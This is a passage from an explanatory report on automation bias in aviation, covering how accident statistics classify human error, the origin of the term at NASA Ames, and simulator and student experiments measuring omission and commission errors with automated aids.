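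These cases show that automation created new ways to fail, but not how often such failures happened. Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 failures, nearly all chosen because people were interacting with automation, so their collection can't show what proportion of all failures were of this kind. It also can't show how many accidents the same automation prevented.

### Investigators changed what they call human error

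John Lauber, a member of the NTSB, argued in a 1989 article for the Flight Safety Foundation that every accident has several causes, and that official findings of "probable cause" often hide the root ones. An example is the China Airlines 747 that lost power in an engine and went into a dive in 1985. According to Lee, the NTSB concluded that the captain was affected by over-reliance on automation, but not significantly by boredom and monotony. Sheridan and Nadler attribute the event to fatigue and boredom, forgotten training and a lack of instrument indications. An analyst could reasonably classify it as an engine failure, a human error or a design fault.

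The crew's share of accidents depends on how an agency counts accidents with several causes. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority examined 589 fatal accidents for which it had enough information. The crew was the primary cause in 76 per cent and at least one of the causes in 88 per cent. With these figures, if an agency switched from counting only primary causes to counting all causes, the crew's share would rise by 12 percentage points without any change in how people flew.

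The choice of accidents matters even more. Boeing data published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1993) attribute 21 of the 29 US hull losses with known causes in 1982–1991, or 72 per cent, to the flight crew. Baker and colleagues, who included turbulence injuries and many less serious events, found pilot error in only about 40 per cent of accidents over nearly the same years. Comparing an older figure for one set of accidents with a recent figure for the other could therefore show a rise or fall even if the human share had not changed.

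The navy's figures could also suggest a steeper rise than occurred, because they count different people's errors. Wiegmann and Shappell's *Human Error and Crew Resource Management Failures in Naval Aviation Mishaps* attributes over 75 per cent of serious mishaps to jets and helicopters in 1990–1996 at least partly to human error. Alkov's 1987 figure was "slightly less than half", but it referred to pilot error, while the later one covers anyone's error. About 70 per cent of the later human-error mishaps involved aircrew, which puts the aircrew share of all serious mishaps at roughly 53 per cent and removes most of the apparent rise.

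There is no natural boundary between human error and other causes of accidents. A National Academies report on aviation safety counts errors by maintenance staff and air traffic controllers as human errors. Alexander describes the psychologist James Reason's wider distinction between active errors by people such as pilots, whose effects appear almost at once, and latent errors by designers or managers, which can go unnoticed for years. If latent errors count, a badly designed valve is a human error too, and very few accidents except those caused by weather would fall outside the human share.

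The evidence that classification rules matter is much stronger than the evidence that investigators changed them in a way that raised the human share over time. Such changes could have affected even the study by Baker and colleagues. Their coder was consistent, but worked from the errors that the NTSB had identified in its reports, and the NTSB's investigators may have become more or less inclined to identify pilot error over 20 years. Extending Boeing's series to the present would be difficult because its *2025 Statistical Summary* has sections on types of occurrence, fatalities and regions, but none on primary causes.

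### Why the share is poor evidence of automation bias

The human share of accidents can rise without people getting worse, because it also depends on how many accidents have other causes. *An Intelligent Evaluation Algorithm for Pilot Flight Training Ability* opens by stating that accidents caused by pilots' errors are becoming more common. It supports this with a figure that pilots caused more than 70 per cent of serious takeoff, approach and landing accidents between 1999 and 2018. We can't tell from a single share for the whole 20 years whether such accidents became more or less common during that time. The paper also cites an increase in errors during manual flying, which is more relevant and would fit Bainbridge's argument about lost skills.

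Even good evidence that people were making more errors would not be evidence of automation bias, because many human errors have nothing to do with an automated aid. In one accident that Baker and colleagues describe, the captain of a DC-9 skipped the hydraulics check on the landing checklist, and the aircraft landed with its wheels up. A table of causes would list that accident under human error, along with one where a crew acted on a false engine warning.

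A falling share would not rule out automation bias either. Errors caused by relying on aids could have become more common among US airline pilots while their other errors declined faster. In one laboratory experiment, people with an automated aid made fewer errors in total, but the aid induced some of the errors they did make.

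## How did researchers come to identify automation bias?

Aviation safety writers worried about complacency long before airliners had flight computers. Approach (2008), the US Navy's aviation safety magazine, reprinted its July 1955 item offering transport squadrons a cure for "over-complacency" among their crews. Complacency in this sense was an attitude that a pilot could have toward the weather or a familiar runway as easily as toward a machine.

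The term "automation bias" was in print by 1996. By then, some researchers had moved from asking how crews felt to testing what information people used when an automated aid was available.

### Complacency in accident and incident reports

An accident in December 1972 linked complacency with automation. Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, was approaching Miami at night when the light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down did not come on. The wheel was down, but the light's bulbs had burned out. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that height over the Everglades, and turned their attention to the light. One of the pilots probably leaned on a control column, which released the altitude hold without anyone noticing. The aircraft slowly descended. A chime sounded when it was 250 feet too low, but nobody responded, and the crash killed 101 people.

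The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes of flight. The pilots evidently assumed that the autopilot was holding altitude, so the case fits the usual idea of complacency. It is not strictly an omission error, because the chime did sound when the plane lost altitude.

Accident investigators see only flights that go badly wrong. The FAA also wanted to learn from lesser incidents, but pilots might not report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA asked NASA to act as a neutral third party. NASA agreed partly because the reports would help its own research on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

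The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 at NASA Ames, a research centre in California. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, mostly from aircrew and air traffic controllers. Over 99 per cent of the relevant reports identified the sender, and staff removed the names before filing the reports.

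Billings and his colleagues were already concerned about automation, including its effects on warnings and alerts. In one of their examples, the computer that processed radar data for controllers in Miami failed for five minutes. The indicator that should have shown that the display had frozen also failed, so the screens looked normal. Omission errors arise in situations like this, where a controller could miss two aircraft on a collision course because the screen does not show it.

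NASA's analysts also used complacency as a code when classifying incidents. They defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a failure to watch, none of which an analyst could measure from a pilot's written account alone.

The word "complacency" remained popular. ISASI's *Proceedings 1977* (1977), from a seminar for air safety investigators, includes the paper "Complacency – It Kills". In 1981 Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, questioned in the title of a paper whether the term was useful for air safety. He wanted experiments to replace the vague definitions.

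Many safety specialists still find the term "complacency" unsatisfactory. Aerossurance's *Complacency* cites a complaint that a well-known system for classifying human error lists complacency as an adverse mental state but doesn't define it. SKYbrary's *Complacency* describes a more general criticism that such words replace one big term with another instead of breaking it down into smaller ones. "The crew was complacent" may mean only that the crew did not notice something, even though it sounds like an explanation.

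### Why accident reports could not establish a bias

China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, looked like a clearer case of relying on automation. In 1985, it was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power, which made it slow down and pull to the right. The autopilot could correct the roll but could not move the rudder to keep the aircraft flying straight. The captain left the autopilot on while he dealt with the engine and the falling speed. When he disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control.

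The NTSB found that the captain had relied too much on the autopilot, had been preoccupied with the engine, and had failed to monitor his flight instruments properly.

That may well be right, but one accident cannot establish a bias. A bias is a tendency, and detecting one requires comparing people with and without an aid, as Skitka did. Nobody could rerun Flight 006 with the captain flying by hand. He would probably have felt the aircraft pulling to the right, but he might also have made some other mistake.

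Both accidents also have competing explanations. The Eastern crew was absorbed in a faulty light, and the China Airlines crew had an engine failure late in a long flight. Those problems alone might have led the crews to neglect their instruments. Investigators also know how the flight ended, which can make an unread instrument seem more conspicuous than it was at the time. And they have no reason to examine the many flights on which crews relied on the autopilot just as heavily and landed safely.

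Without such comparisons, complacency is easy to find almost anywhere. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reviewed NTSB reports on accidents attributed to pilot error and suggested that complacency "could have been a factor in many of these occurrences". It defined complacency as being pleased with oneself, which is hard to rule out from an accident report.

### The first experiments on complacency

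Parasuraman, then at the Catholic University of America in Washington, was among the researchers who took up Wiener's challenge. He, Indramani Singh and Robert Molloy developed a questionnaire to measure a person's potential for complacency. According to MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), they asked 139 students to rate 20 items on a five-point scale, then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together. The answers formed five groups, including trust in automation, reliance on it and confidence in it.

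A questionnaire about attitudes can't show whether people who hold them miss more faults. In 1993 the same three researchers published an experiment that measured performance directly. Participants carried out simulated flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored for engine faults. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed the failures easily in both conditions.

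Wiener had asked for this kind of evidence, but it could not explain why a pilot would obey a wrong message. To explain that, researchers needed to know how people weigh one source of information against another.

### What each discipline contributed

Mosier was already studying such decisions at NASA Ames. In 1992 she, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani published a simulator study of electronic checklists, in which crews had to decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. She then began working with Skitka, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, probably in about 1993 or 1994. Their first joint papers date from 1994, and Skitka's final report to NASA, which cites a paper from 1998, describes four years of collaboration.

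The monitoring problem and the equipment to study it both came from human factors research. NASA Ames had developed W/PANES by 1989, and it ran on an ordinary personal computer, so Skitka could test large numbers of students in Chicago while Mosier tested professional pilots in simulators in California. The students were easier to recruit, but the pilots' behaviour was better evidence of what happens in a cockpit.

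Social psychology offered possible explanations. One came from research on persuasion, in which Shelly Chaiken had distinguished people who weigh the arguments in a message from people who use a shortcut, such as how much they like the speaker. This kind of shortcut is the "heuristic" in the definition of automation bias.

Another explanation was social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75 per cent as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task much like monitoring gauges. If people watch less carefully because a colleague is also watching, they might do the same with a computer. Skitka therefore asked students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load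 responsibility" for the gauges. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors of both kinds.

The comparison with human colleagues left open whether a second crew member would make a pilot more or less vigilant. Other experiments had found that people often perform better in company, especially on familiar tasks. In one from 1920, 93 per cent of participants produced more word associations when other people were present. Skitka therefore tested students both alone and in pairs.

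Social psychologists had also found that people are less prone to many biases when they feel accountable, that is, when they expect to have to justify what they do. Mosier and Skitka took up this idea early. They co-wrote *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994), a one-page abstract presented at a human factors conference that October. They were therefore studying a possible remedy before the bias had an established name.

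Finally, Skitka tested for bias with a method from research on judgment, which compares people's answers to stories that differ in only one detail. In an example she describes, two travellers reach the airport 30 minutes late after the same delays. One learns that her flight left on time, the other that hers left three minutes ago. Both have missed their flights, but many people expect the second traveller to feel worse. Because only the departure time differs, it must account for the difference in people's answers. In her own written scenarios, Skitka varied how reliable the computer and the gauges were and told students the figures. If students had favoured the computer even when the gauges were equally or more reliable, that would have been evidence of a bias towards automation itself.

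### When the term appeared

Mosier, Skitka and Korte wrote a paper on the psychology of flight crews and automation for a 1994 volume edited by Mouloua and Parasuraman. The two editors also organised a meeting that year for researchers, developers and users of automation (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998, in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*). Neither the paper nor the October abstract has "automation bias" in its title, but Skitka later cited the paper among the research that had identified the two types of error.

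The term was in use by 1996. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) presented *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* at a symposium in Dayton, Ohio, in August. They put the term in quotation marks and described the bias as "possible". Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) were more confident in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Their abstract states that recent research had indicated the presence of automation bias, and defines the term and both types of error.

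Mosier and Skitka also published a book chapter that year, "Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids: Made for Each Other?", which later researchers often cite for the definition of automation bias. It is unclear which of these texts came first, and the term may have appeared earlier in a conference paper or an internal NASA document.

The term "automation bias" dates to the mid-1990s, although the two best-known journal articles on it came out later in the decade. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, calls the bias "a recently documented factor". *Does automation bias decision-making?*, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), uses "bias" as a verb in its title.

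The 1999 article compared students with and without an automated aid. In her final report, Skitka explains that she wanted such a comparison to examine more directly a "working assumption" the team's research had relied on, that automation could make people less vigilant. The researchers therefore seem to have named the bias before they published their most direct test of whether people miss more with an aid. The 1996 papers are thus better evidence of when the idea took shape than of how well the researchers had established it.

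### Why the research began in aviation

NASA paid for much of the work. It funded Skitka's research through a cooperative agreement between NASA Ames and her university, and Mosier worked at Ames through a university foundation. NASA was interested in the results because part of its job was to make flying safer, and airlines were introducing more automated cockpits.

Ames also had an unusual combination of resources. Its aviation safety office ran the incident-reporting system and included an experimental research group. The centre had flight simulators, and its researchers could recruit professional pilots. A pattern in the incident reports could therefore suggest an experiment that researchers at the same centre could run.

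NASA had a long-standing research programme on cockpit automation, and someone in it was interested in how pilots make decisions. This probably explains why aviation came first better than the use of simulators does, since nuclear operators also trained on them.

### How nuclear plants entered the story

The researchers presented automation bias as a problem that could arise beyond aviation. In their 1996 abstract, Mosier and colleagues wrote that fields "as disparate as nuclear power plants and medical diagnostics" were also becoming more automated. Skitka and colleagues opened their 1999 article by noting that computerised aids were increasingly common in intensive care units, nuclear plants and cockpits, though their experiment used a simulated flight task.

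These sentences describe where the equipment was spreading, but they don't report that anyone had observed automation bias in a reactor control room. Skitka came closest to testing it by asking 61 students to imagine they were shift supervisors. Similarly, the abstract of Scerbo and Mouloua's volume names nuclear power alongside aviation, medicine and driving, but none of the paper titles in the table of contents mentions nuclear power.

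Some later summaries use the same list of workplaces but describe automation bias as a growing problem in them, although the original statement was about the spread of computers. The summaries do not claim that Mosier and Skitka studied nuclear operators, but a reader could easily assume that somebody had studied them.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported on the 1999 article and commented that the student results "should set off alarm bells of concern about modern cockpit design". These results were only indirect evidence about airline crews, though, and Mosier's experiments with professional pilots were a more direct test.

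## What did airline pilots do when an automated aid was wrong?

In flight simulators, pilots often followed automated aids that were wrong, and they often missed mistakes that the aids did not report. Four studies published between 1992 and 2001 support this, each using a different kind of aid: an electronic checklist, a route planner, the systems of a glass cockpit, and a device that diagnosed ice on the aircraft.

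In the 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots missed about 55 per cent of the errors that the automation made silently, and every pilot shut down an engine because of a false fire message. But that study had no comparison group of pilots flying without the aid. The icing study did, and it gives the best evidence that wrong advice can leave pilots worse off than no advice.

### An electronic checklist

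The earliest of the four studies drew on a simulator experiment at NASA Ames. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, wanted to know how much of a checklist to automate. Twelve two-pilot crews from one airline flew a routine trip of four short legs in a simulator of an advanced twin-engine airliner. Four crews had a paper checklist, and the other eight had one of two electronic versions on a touch screen.

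In the manual version, a pilot had to touch each item on the list. The system then checked the aircraft, for example to see whether the flaps were at 25 degrees, and turned the item amber if it was not done. The automatic version checked every item it could sense as soon as a pilot opened the list and showed the completed ones in green, so the pilot had to deal only with the rest. This saved effort but took away the crew's reason to look at each item.

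*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) analysed how crews responded when a bird strike during the trip damaged the engines and set off a fire warning. The electronic checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine, and the best decision was to leave both running. One of the four crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, as did two of the four with the manual electronic version and three of the four with the automatic electronic version. One of those last three restarted the engine immediately.

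Aviation Today reports that 25 per cent of crews with paper checklists and 75 per cent of crews with automatic ones shut down an engine. These percentages make the result seem stronger than the counts do, which were one crew out of four and three out of four. If the type of checklist had made no difference, and four of the eight crews would have shut down an engine anyway, chance would have put at least three of those four in the automatic group about 24 per cent of the time.

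Crews with more automated checklists discussed fewer pieces of information about the problem, although they talked about as much overall. This is consistent with the idea that the checklist replaced some of their own diagnosis. However, an observer in the simulator rated the automatic crews no worse than the paper crews for awareness and sharing of work during the emergency. Those ratings don't support the idea that the automatic checklist harmed performance, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a crew can work together well and still reach the wrong decision.

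### A poor route through storms

A planning aid can make wrong predictions, which are harder for a pilot to check than a checklist aid's mistakes about what has already happened. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

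All the pilots had a map with current and forecast weather, and a computer that calculated the fuel and time each route would need. Ten pilots had to draw their own routes by selecting one navigation point after another. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they chose, such as no more than light turbulence. The last ten could do both, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

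Every pilot worked through the same four cases. The third was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered across a wide area. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. A western route was the better choice because thunderstorms in Texas can grow quickly, and the gap might have closed.

| | Drew own routes | Could ask for a route | Received a route automatically |
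|---|---|---|---|
| First case: took the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| First case: worked out more than one route | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Third case: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Third case: chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In the first case, pilots who could get a route from the computer explored less, but all the pilots chose reasonable routes north of the storm. Those who drew their own tended to leave more room between the route and the storm. Layton and colleagues explain that these pilots had to zoom in on the map to choose each leg, which let them see how close an option came to the storm. Some then asked themselves what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country and decided that it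 was fine.

In the third case, nine of the ten pilots who automatically received the poor route worked out an alternative in another direction, more than in either of the other groups. Surprisingly, four of the ten still chose the poor route. Several had drawn or requested a western route but rejected it only because it passed through moderate turbulence near the end. They then fell back on the computer's suggestion, which they examined less critically. At least one of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

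These pilots did not simply accept the computer's first suggestion. Layton and his colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation because it did not identify which part of the pilots' reasoning the computer had changed. The pilots' choice can still count as a commission error, since they followed a bad recommendation even though the weather maps gave them reason to doubt it.

Pilots who drew routes by hand did not always draw good ones either. One pilot drew the same eastern route without the computer's suggestion, by choosing whichever next point looked best and never comparing whole routes. Another went all the way around the eastern side of the storms, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

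In the second case, the computer clearly helped. Its route went north of a storm, with a tailwind. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. The computer automatically gave ten other pilots the northern route, and all ten took it. If they had followed the computer less readily, they might have done better in the third case but worse in this one.

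The fourth case had no clear right answer. The computer suggested passing north of an isolated storm, which would save about three minutes, but the storm was moving that way. Seven of the ten pilots who automatically received the suggestion took the northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. This difference could be due to chance.

### Silent errors and a false fire alarm

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues designed their 1998 study to look for both omission and commission errors. They recruited 25 airline pilots who flew glass-cockpit aircraft. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flights, the automation failed in four ways:

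- It misloaded an altitude.
- It misloaded a heading.
- It misloaded a radio frequency.
- The EICAS, the display that reports engine faults, announced an engine fire when there was none.

The first three failures tested for omission errors. The automation gave no warning that it had loaded the wrong value, so a pilot had to compare the displays with the instruction to notice the error. In real flying, a wrong altitude or heading could take an aircraft towards other traffic. A wrong frequency would usually be less dangerous, and the pilot would probably discover it when a controller didn't reply to a call.

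Pilots missed about 55 per cent of these opportunities to catch an error. They were experienced professionals doing a familiar kind of task, so not knowing what the displays meant can't explain the result. They caught the other 45 per cent, so they were checking some of the time.

The 55 per cent figure is the proportion of automation failures that pilots missed, not the proportion of flights on which they make an omission error. Suppose an aircraft's systems misloaded one instruction in 10,000. Out of 100,000 instructions they would misload ten, and pilots who missed 55 per cent of those would miss five or six. The danger also depends on how often the automation fails, which the study did not measure.

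The fire message tested for commission errors. While preparing for the flights, the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of an engine fire. None of those indicators supported the message, but every pilot shut down the engine.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Aviation Today reports that they also thought it would be safer to leave the engine running if nothing else indicated a fire. So they knew the rule that would have prevented the error but didn't apply it.

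A pilot might reasonably shut down an engine on weak evidence of a fire, because a real fire can destroy an aircraft, while airliners can fly safely after losing an engine. This defence of the pilots' decision is less convincing because they did not offer it themselves, and their answers suggested otherwise. Checking the other indicators would also have taken little time compared with the rest of the flight.

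As with the students' scores in W/PANES, the shutdown alone doesn't reveal whether a pilot looked at the other indicators first.

### Phantom memory

The researchers asked the pilots what had led them to shut down the engine. Sixty-seven per cent recalled at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown only the message. The researchers called this "phantom memory".

A pilot who remembers a second indicator may have misread a display at the time, but it seems more likely that the memory formed later. People often fill gaps in a memory with whatever normally goes with an event, and pilots learn that a fire usually produces several signs together. The pilots in the study had also been reminded of those signs before flying, which may have made them easier to "remember". Or some pilots may have been justifying a decision that now looked hasty, perhaps without realising it. The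 study can't separate these explanations, because the pilots gave their accounts only after the event.

Phantom memory makes automation bias harder to find outside the laboratory. Suppose an airline pilot shuts down a healthy engine, then honestly but wrongly reports that the engine temperature was also high. Without a recording to contradict the report, an analyst would probably classify this commission error as an instrument fault followed by a sensible decision. NASA's incident-reporting system relies on such written accounts, so a count of commission errors taken from it could easily be too low.

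The memories also matter for training, because pilots who believe they checked have no reason to change how they respond to the next warning. In the 1998 study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect.

### Wrong advice about ice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested what happens when an aid misdiagnoses a real problem. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition but not how to respond to it, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Both displays were sometimes inaccurate.

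Ice can stall either the wings or the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back that keeps the aircraft balanced. Pilots normally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. The usual recovery from a tailplane stall is nearly the opposite, pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps, so advice based on the wrong diagnosis can make the situation worse.

The researchers recorded how often the aircraft stalled, and how often it had an early buffet, the shaking that can warn of a stall.

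| Share of approaches | No aid | Accurate advice | Inaccurate advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early buffet | 20.56% | 7.87% | 73.61% |
| Stall | 30.00% | 18.08% | 88.89% |

Accurate advice reduced stalls by about two fifths, but inaccurate advice made them almost three times as common as they were with no advice. Pilots without advice avoided a stall in 70 per cent of approaches, so pilots could often cope using the aircraft's behaviour and their other instruments. Pilots given inaccurate advice presumably had much the same information, but they avoided a stall in only 11 per cent of approaches.

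The unaided pilots had no false directive to follow, but Sarter and Schroeder could still compare the groups because they measured stalls, which can happen with or without bad advice. However, a stall is not always a commission error. The unaided pilots stalled in 30 per cent of approaches, so some of the pilots who received inaccurate advice would have stalled without it.

The figures also suggest that such an aid would need to be right more than about 83 per cent of the time to reduce stalls overall, assuming that the stall rates after correct and incorrect advice stayed the same whatever its reliability. An aid that was right 90 per cent of the time would lead to stalls in about 25 per cent of approaches, compared with 30 per cent without one. If it was right only 75 per cent of the time, the rate would be about 36 per cent. Even an aid above the threshold would cause some stalls that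 unaided pilots would have avoided. In practice the stall rates might change, because pilots could learn to distrust an aid that was often wrong.

Inaccurate advice did more harm when it came from the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot using a status display still has to choose a response to the diagnosis, which gives one more chance to notice that something is wrong. But a pilot who accepts a false diagnosis may still choose the wrong response.

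### How much weight the studies can bear

All four samples were small, which weakens some of the results more than others. In the route study, four of the ten pilots who automatically received the poor route chose it, compared with one of the ten who drew their own. If both groups had been equally likely to choose it, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. This result and the checklist result together suggest that aids can lead pilots towards a bad decision, but neither shows how strong this effect is.

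The icing result is much harder to attribute to chance. The same aided pilots received accurate advice on some approaches and inaccurate advice on others, so differences in skill between groups can't explain why their stall rate rose from 18 to 89 per cent when the advice was wrong. The comparison with the unaided group is weaker, because that group had only nine pilots and a few unusually skilled ones could have lowered its stall rate.

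The 1998 study included only one false directive, which concerned an engine fire, and every pilot followed it. Pilots practise responding to a fire until the response is nearly automatic, and they know that delay can be dangerous. They might have been far more sceptical of a message telling them to shut off a cabin fan. Averaging over several kinds of false directive would have given a better estimate of how often pilots make commission errors.

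That study also had no unaided group, so it could not show how many of the omission errors the automation caused, because pilots who set altitudes and frequencies by hand sometimes set them wrongly and fail to notice. Skitka later included an unaided group in her experiment with students.

Pilots' expectations may also have affected the results, because airlines use simulators to rehearse emergencies. A pilot who expects faults may watch the instruments more closely than on an ordinary flight. If so, the 55 per cent figure would understate how often pilots miss silent errors on real flights, where months may pass without one. The study could also overstate the rate of commission errors, because a pilot who expects an engine fire as part of the exercise may believe the message more readily, and shutting down a simulated engine puts no passengers at risk.

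Pilots' reliance on an aid may also change as they gain experience with it. Participants in the route study spent about an hour and a half learning a system they had never used. An airline pilot might use the same system for years, and could learn that it treats forecasts as certain. But years of good routes could also make the pilot less inclined to question a bad one.

Later research found omission and commission errors in two-pilot crews as well as in pilots working alone. In two experiments with 13 civil pilots, however, a system for managing complex faults on modern aircraft made the pilots' decisions more accurate and the pilots less complacent about its advice.

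Engineers are still developing aids similar to those tested in the 1990s. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) describes a checklist intended to help crews deal with faults under time pressure. To test such a checklist for automation bias, researchers would have to make it wrong on some flights and compare crews who used it with crews who did not, as the NASA experiment did with its bird strike. They would need many more than four crews in each group.

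## Do people miss more with an automated aid than without one?

When an automated aid fails to announce an event, people using the aid are more likely to miss it than people working without one. In the experiment with the clearest comparison, students with an aid missed 41 per cent of these events, and students without one missed 3 per cent. The students with the aid still made fewer errors in total, because the aid was usually right.

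Skitka and colleagues published this experiment in 1999. Unlike the 1998 study of pilots, it included a group who did the same task without the aid.

### The experiment

Eighty undergraduates used the W/PANES flight simulation one at a time, forty of them with the aid. After two practice runs, each student completed eight flights, lasting 67 minutes in all, with a break halfway. The joystick task ran throughout and demanded the most constant attention.

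Of the 100 events, 22 were markers on the map, 56 were single gauges entering their red zones, and 22 were three gauges entering their red zones together. Each marker colour and each gauge had its own button, and three gauges together required a separate reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a student who looked away for longer could miss the event.

The aid gave correct messages about 88 events, no message about six and incorrect messages about six, so it failed once every five or six minutes. Each set of six failures included two events of each type. Students in the unaided group had the same map and gauges, which were always accurate, but received no messages.

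### What the students missed

Of the six events that the aid did not announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. That is about 95 misses in 234 opportunities, compared with about seven in 240. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. (The statistical test in Skitka's report to NASA is labelled as if it covered only 64 students, but recalculating it from her averages gives the printed result only with 79, so the label is probably a misprint.)

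The report also states that students with the aid were 65 per cent accurate on these six events. That conflicts with the average of 2.44 events they missed, which implies 59 per cent accuracy. Aviation Today, reporting on the journal article, gives the share missed as 41 per cent, which agrees with the lower figure. The 65 per cent may have come from the commission errors, because students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, which is also 65 per cent. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of the wrong directives, and nine followed all six.

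The students missed events even though they believed the aid would miss some. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent.

Students who estimated that the aid was wrong more often tended to make fewer omission and commission errors. Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, but her table of correlations supports the one given here. Distrust may have led some students to check more, or checking more may have led them to discover more of the aid's failures.

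Students with the aid did no better at the joystick tracking task than students without it, and the two groups rated the experiment as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high. If the students with the aid saved attention by watching the gauges less, this did not improve their tracking.

### Fewer errors in total

Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Subtracting Skitka's averages from the number of events shows where the errors occurred.

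| Average errors per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| Six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Six events with a wrong directive | 3.92 | 0 (inferred) |
| All 100 events | 11.33 | 16.32 |

With the aid, students' total errors fell from about 16.3 to 11.3. But more than half of the remaining errors, about 6.4, came from the 12 events where the aid had failed, which made up an eighth of all events.

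Skitka does not report how the unaided students did on the six events in the third row. Her total for those students adds up only if all six counted as correct, which makes sense if they usually had nothing to respond to. The aid reduced errors by about nine on the other 94 events, but its wrong directives added about four on these six.

According to the summary of the 1999 article, unaided participants "out-performed" those with the aid on a monitoring task. This is true of the six unannounced events, but someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the aid made students worse overall. The overall improvement with the aid is less certain than the increase in misses. If the aid had no effect on the total number of errors, a difference of five or more would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

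The totals also combine two scoring rules. On the six unannounced events, pressing any button counted as noticing the event, while on the other 88 only the correct response counted. This probably explains why unaided students made errors on 18 per cent of the 88 events but missed only 3 per cent of the six, although both sets would have looked much the same to them. In most of their errors, they presumably noticed the event but pressed the wrong button.

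If unaided students missed 3 per cent of events throughout, they overlooked about three of the 94 real events. Students with the aid missed nearly that many among just the six events it didn't announce. The aid may therefore have improved the total mainly by telling students which button to press, with little or no reduction in the number of events they overlooked. We can't tell from the published averages, because they don't separate wrong responses from missed events on the other 88.

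Skitka notes that students were almost exactly as reliable as the aid, which handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. They made about five errors on events the aid got right and avoided an error on between five and six of the 12 it got wrong, so they did not simply copy it, but the two differences almost cancelled out.

If students' error rates had stayed the same, the aid would have had to fail on about 20 of the 100 events for them to make as many errors with it as without it. But they would probably have relied less on an aid that failed that often.

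### Other experiments with an unaided group

Many experiments on automation bias can't test whether an aid makes people miss more. For example, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, measured only commission errors. Participants had no chance to correct anything before they saw the AI's advice.

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues could measure both kinds of error. Unlike in the 1999 design, the same students prescribed with and without alerts, so differences in ability between two groups can't explain the result. In every version of the task, the share of unsafe orders that students missed was 24 to 33 percentage points higher with the faulty software than without it. The versions included short drug lists, long ones, and short ones with an interruption to calculate a dose.

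The medical students in that experiment missed more with the aid even though they had only one task, apart from the interruptions. The prevailing view had been that automation bias occurred only when people had several tasks to do at once, as in W/PANES.

As in W/PANES, the benefit was large when the software worked. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 59 per cent compared with no alerts, while faulty software increased them by 87 per cent. By these figures, the software would have to work correctly in about 60 per cent of scenarios for students to do as well with it as without it. That threshold applies to scenarios that each contained an unsafe order, a far higher rate than on a real ward.

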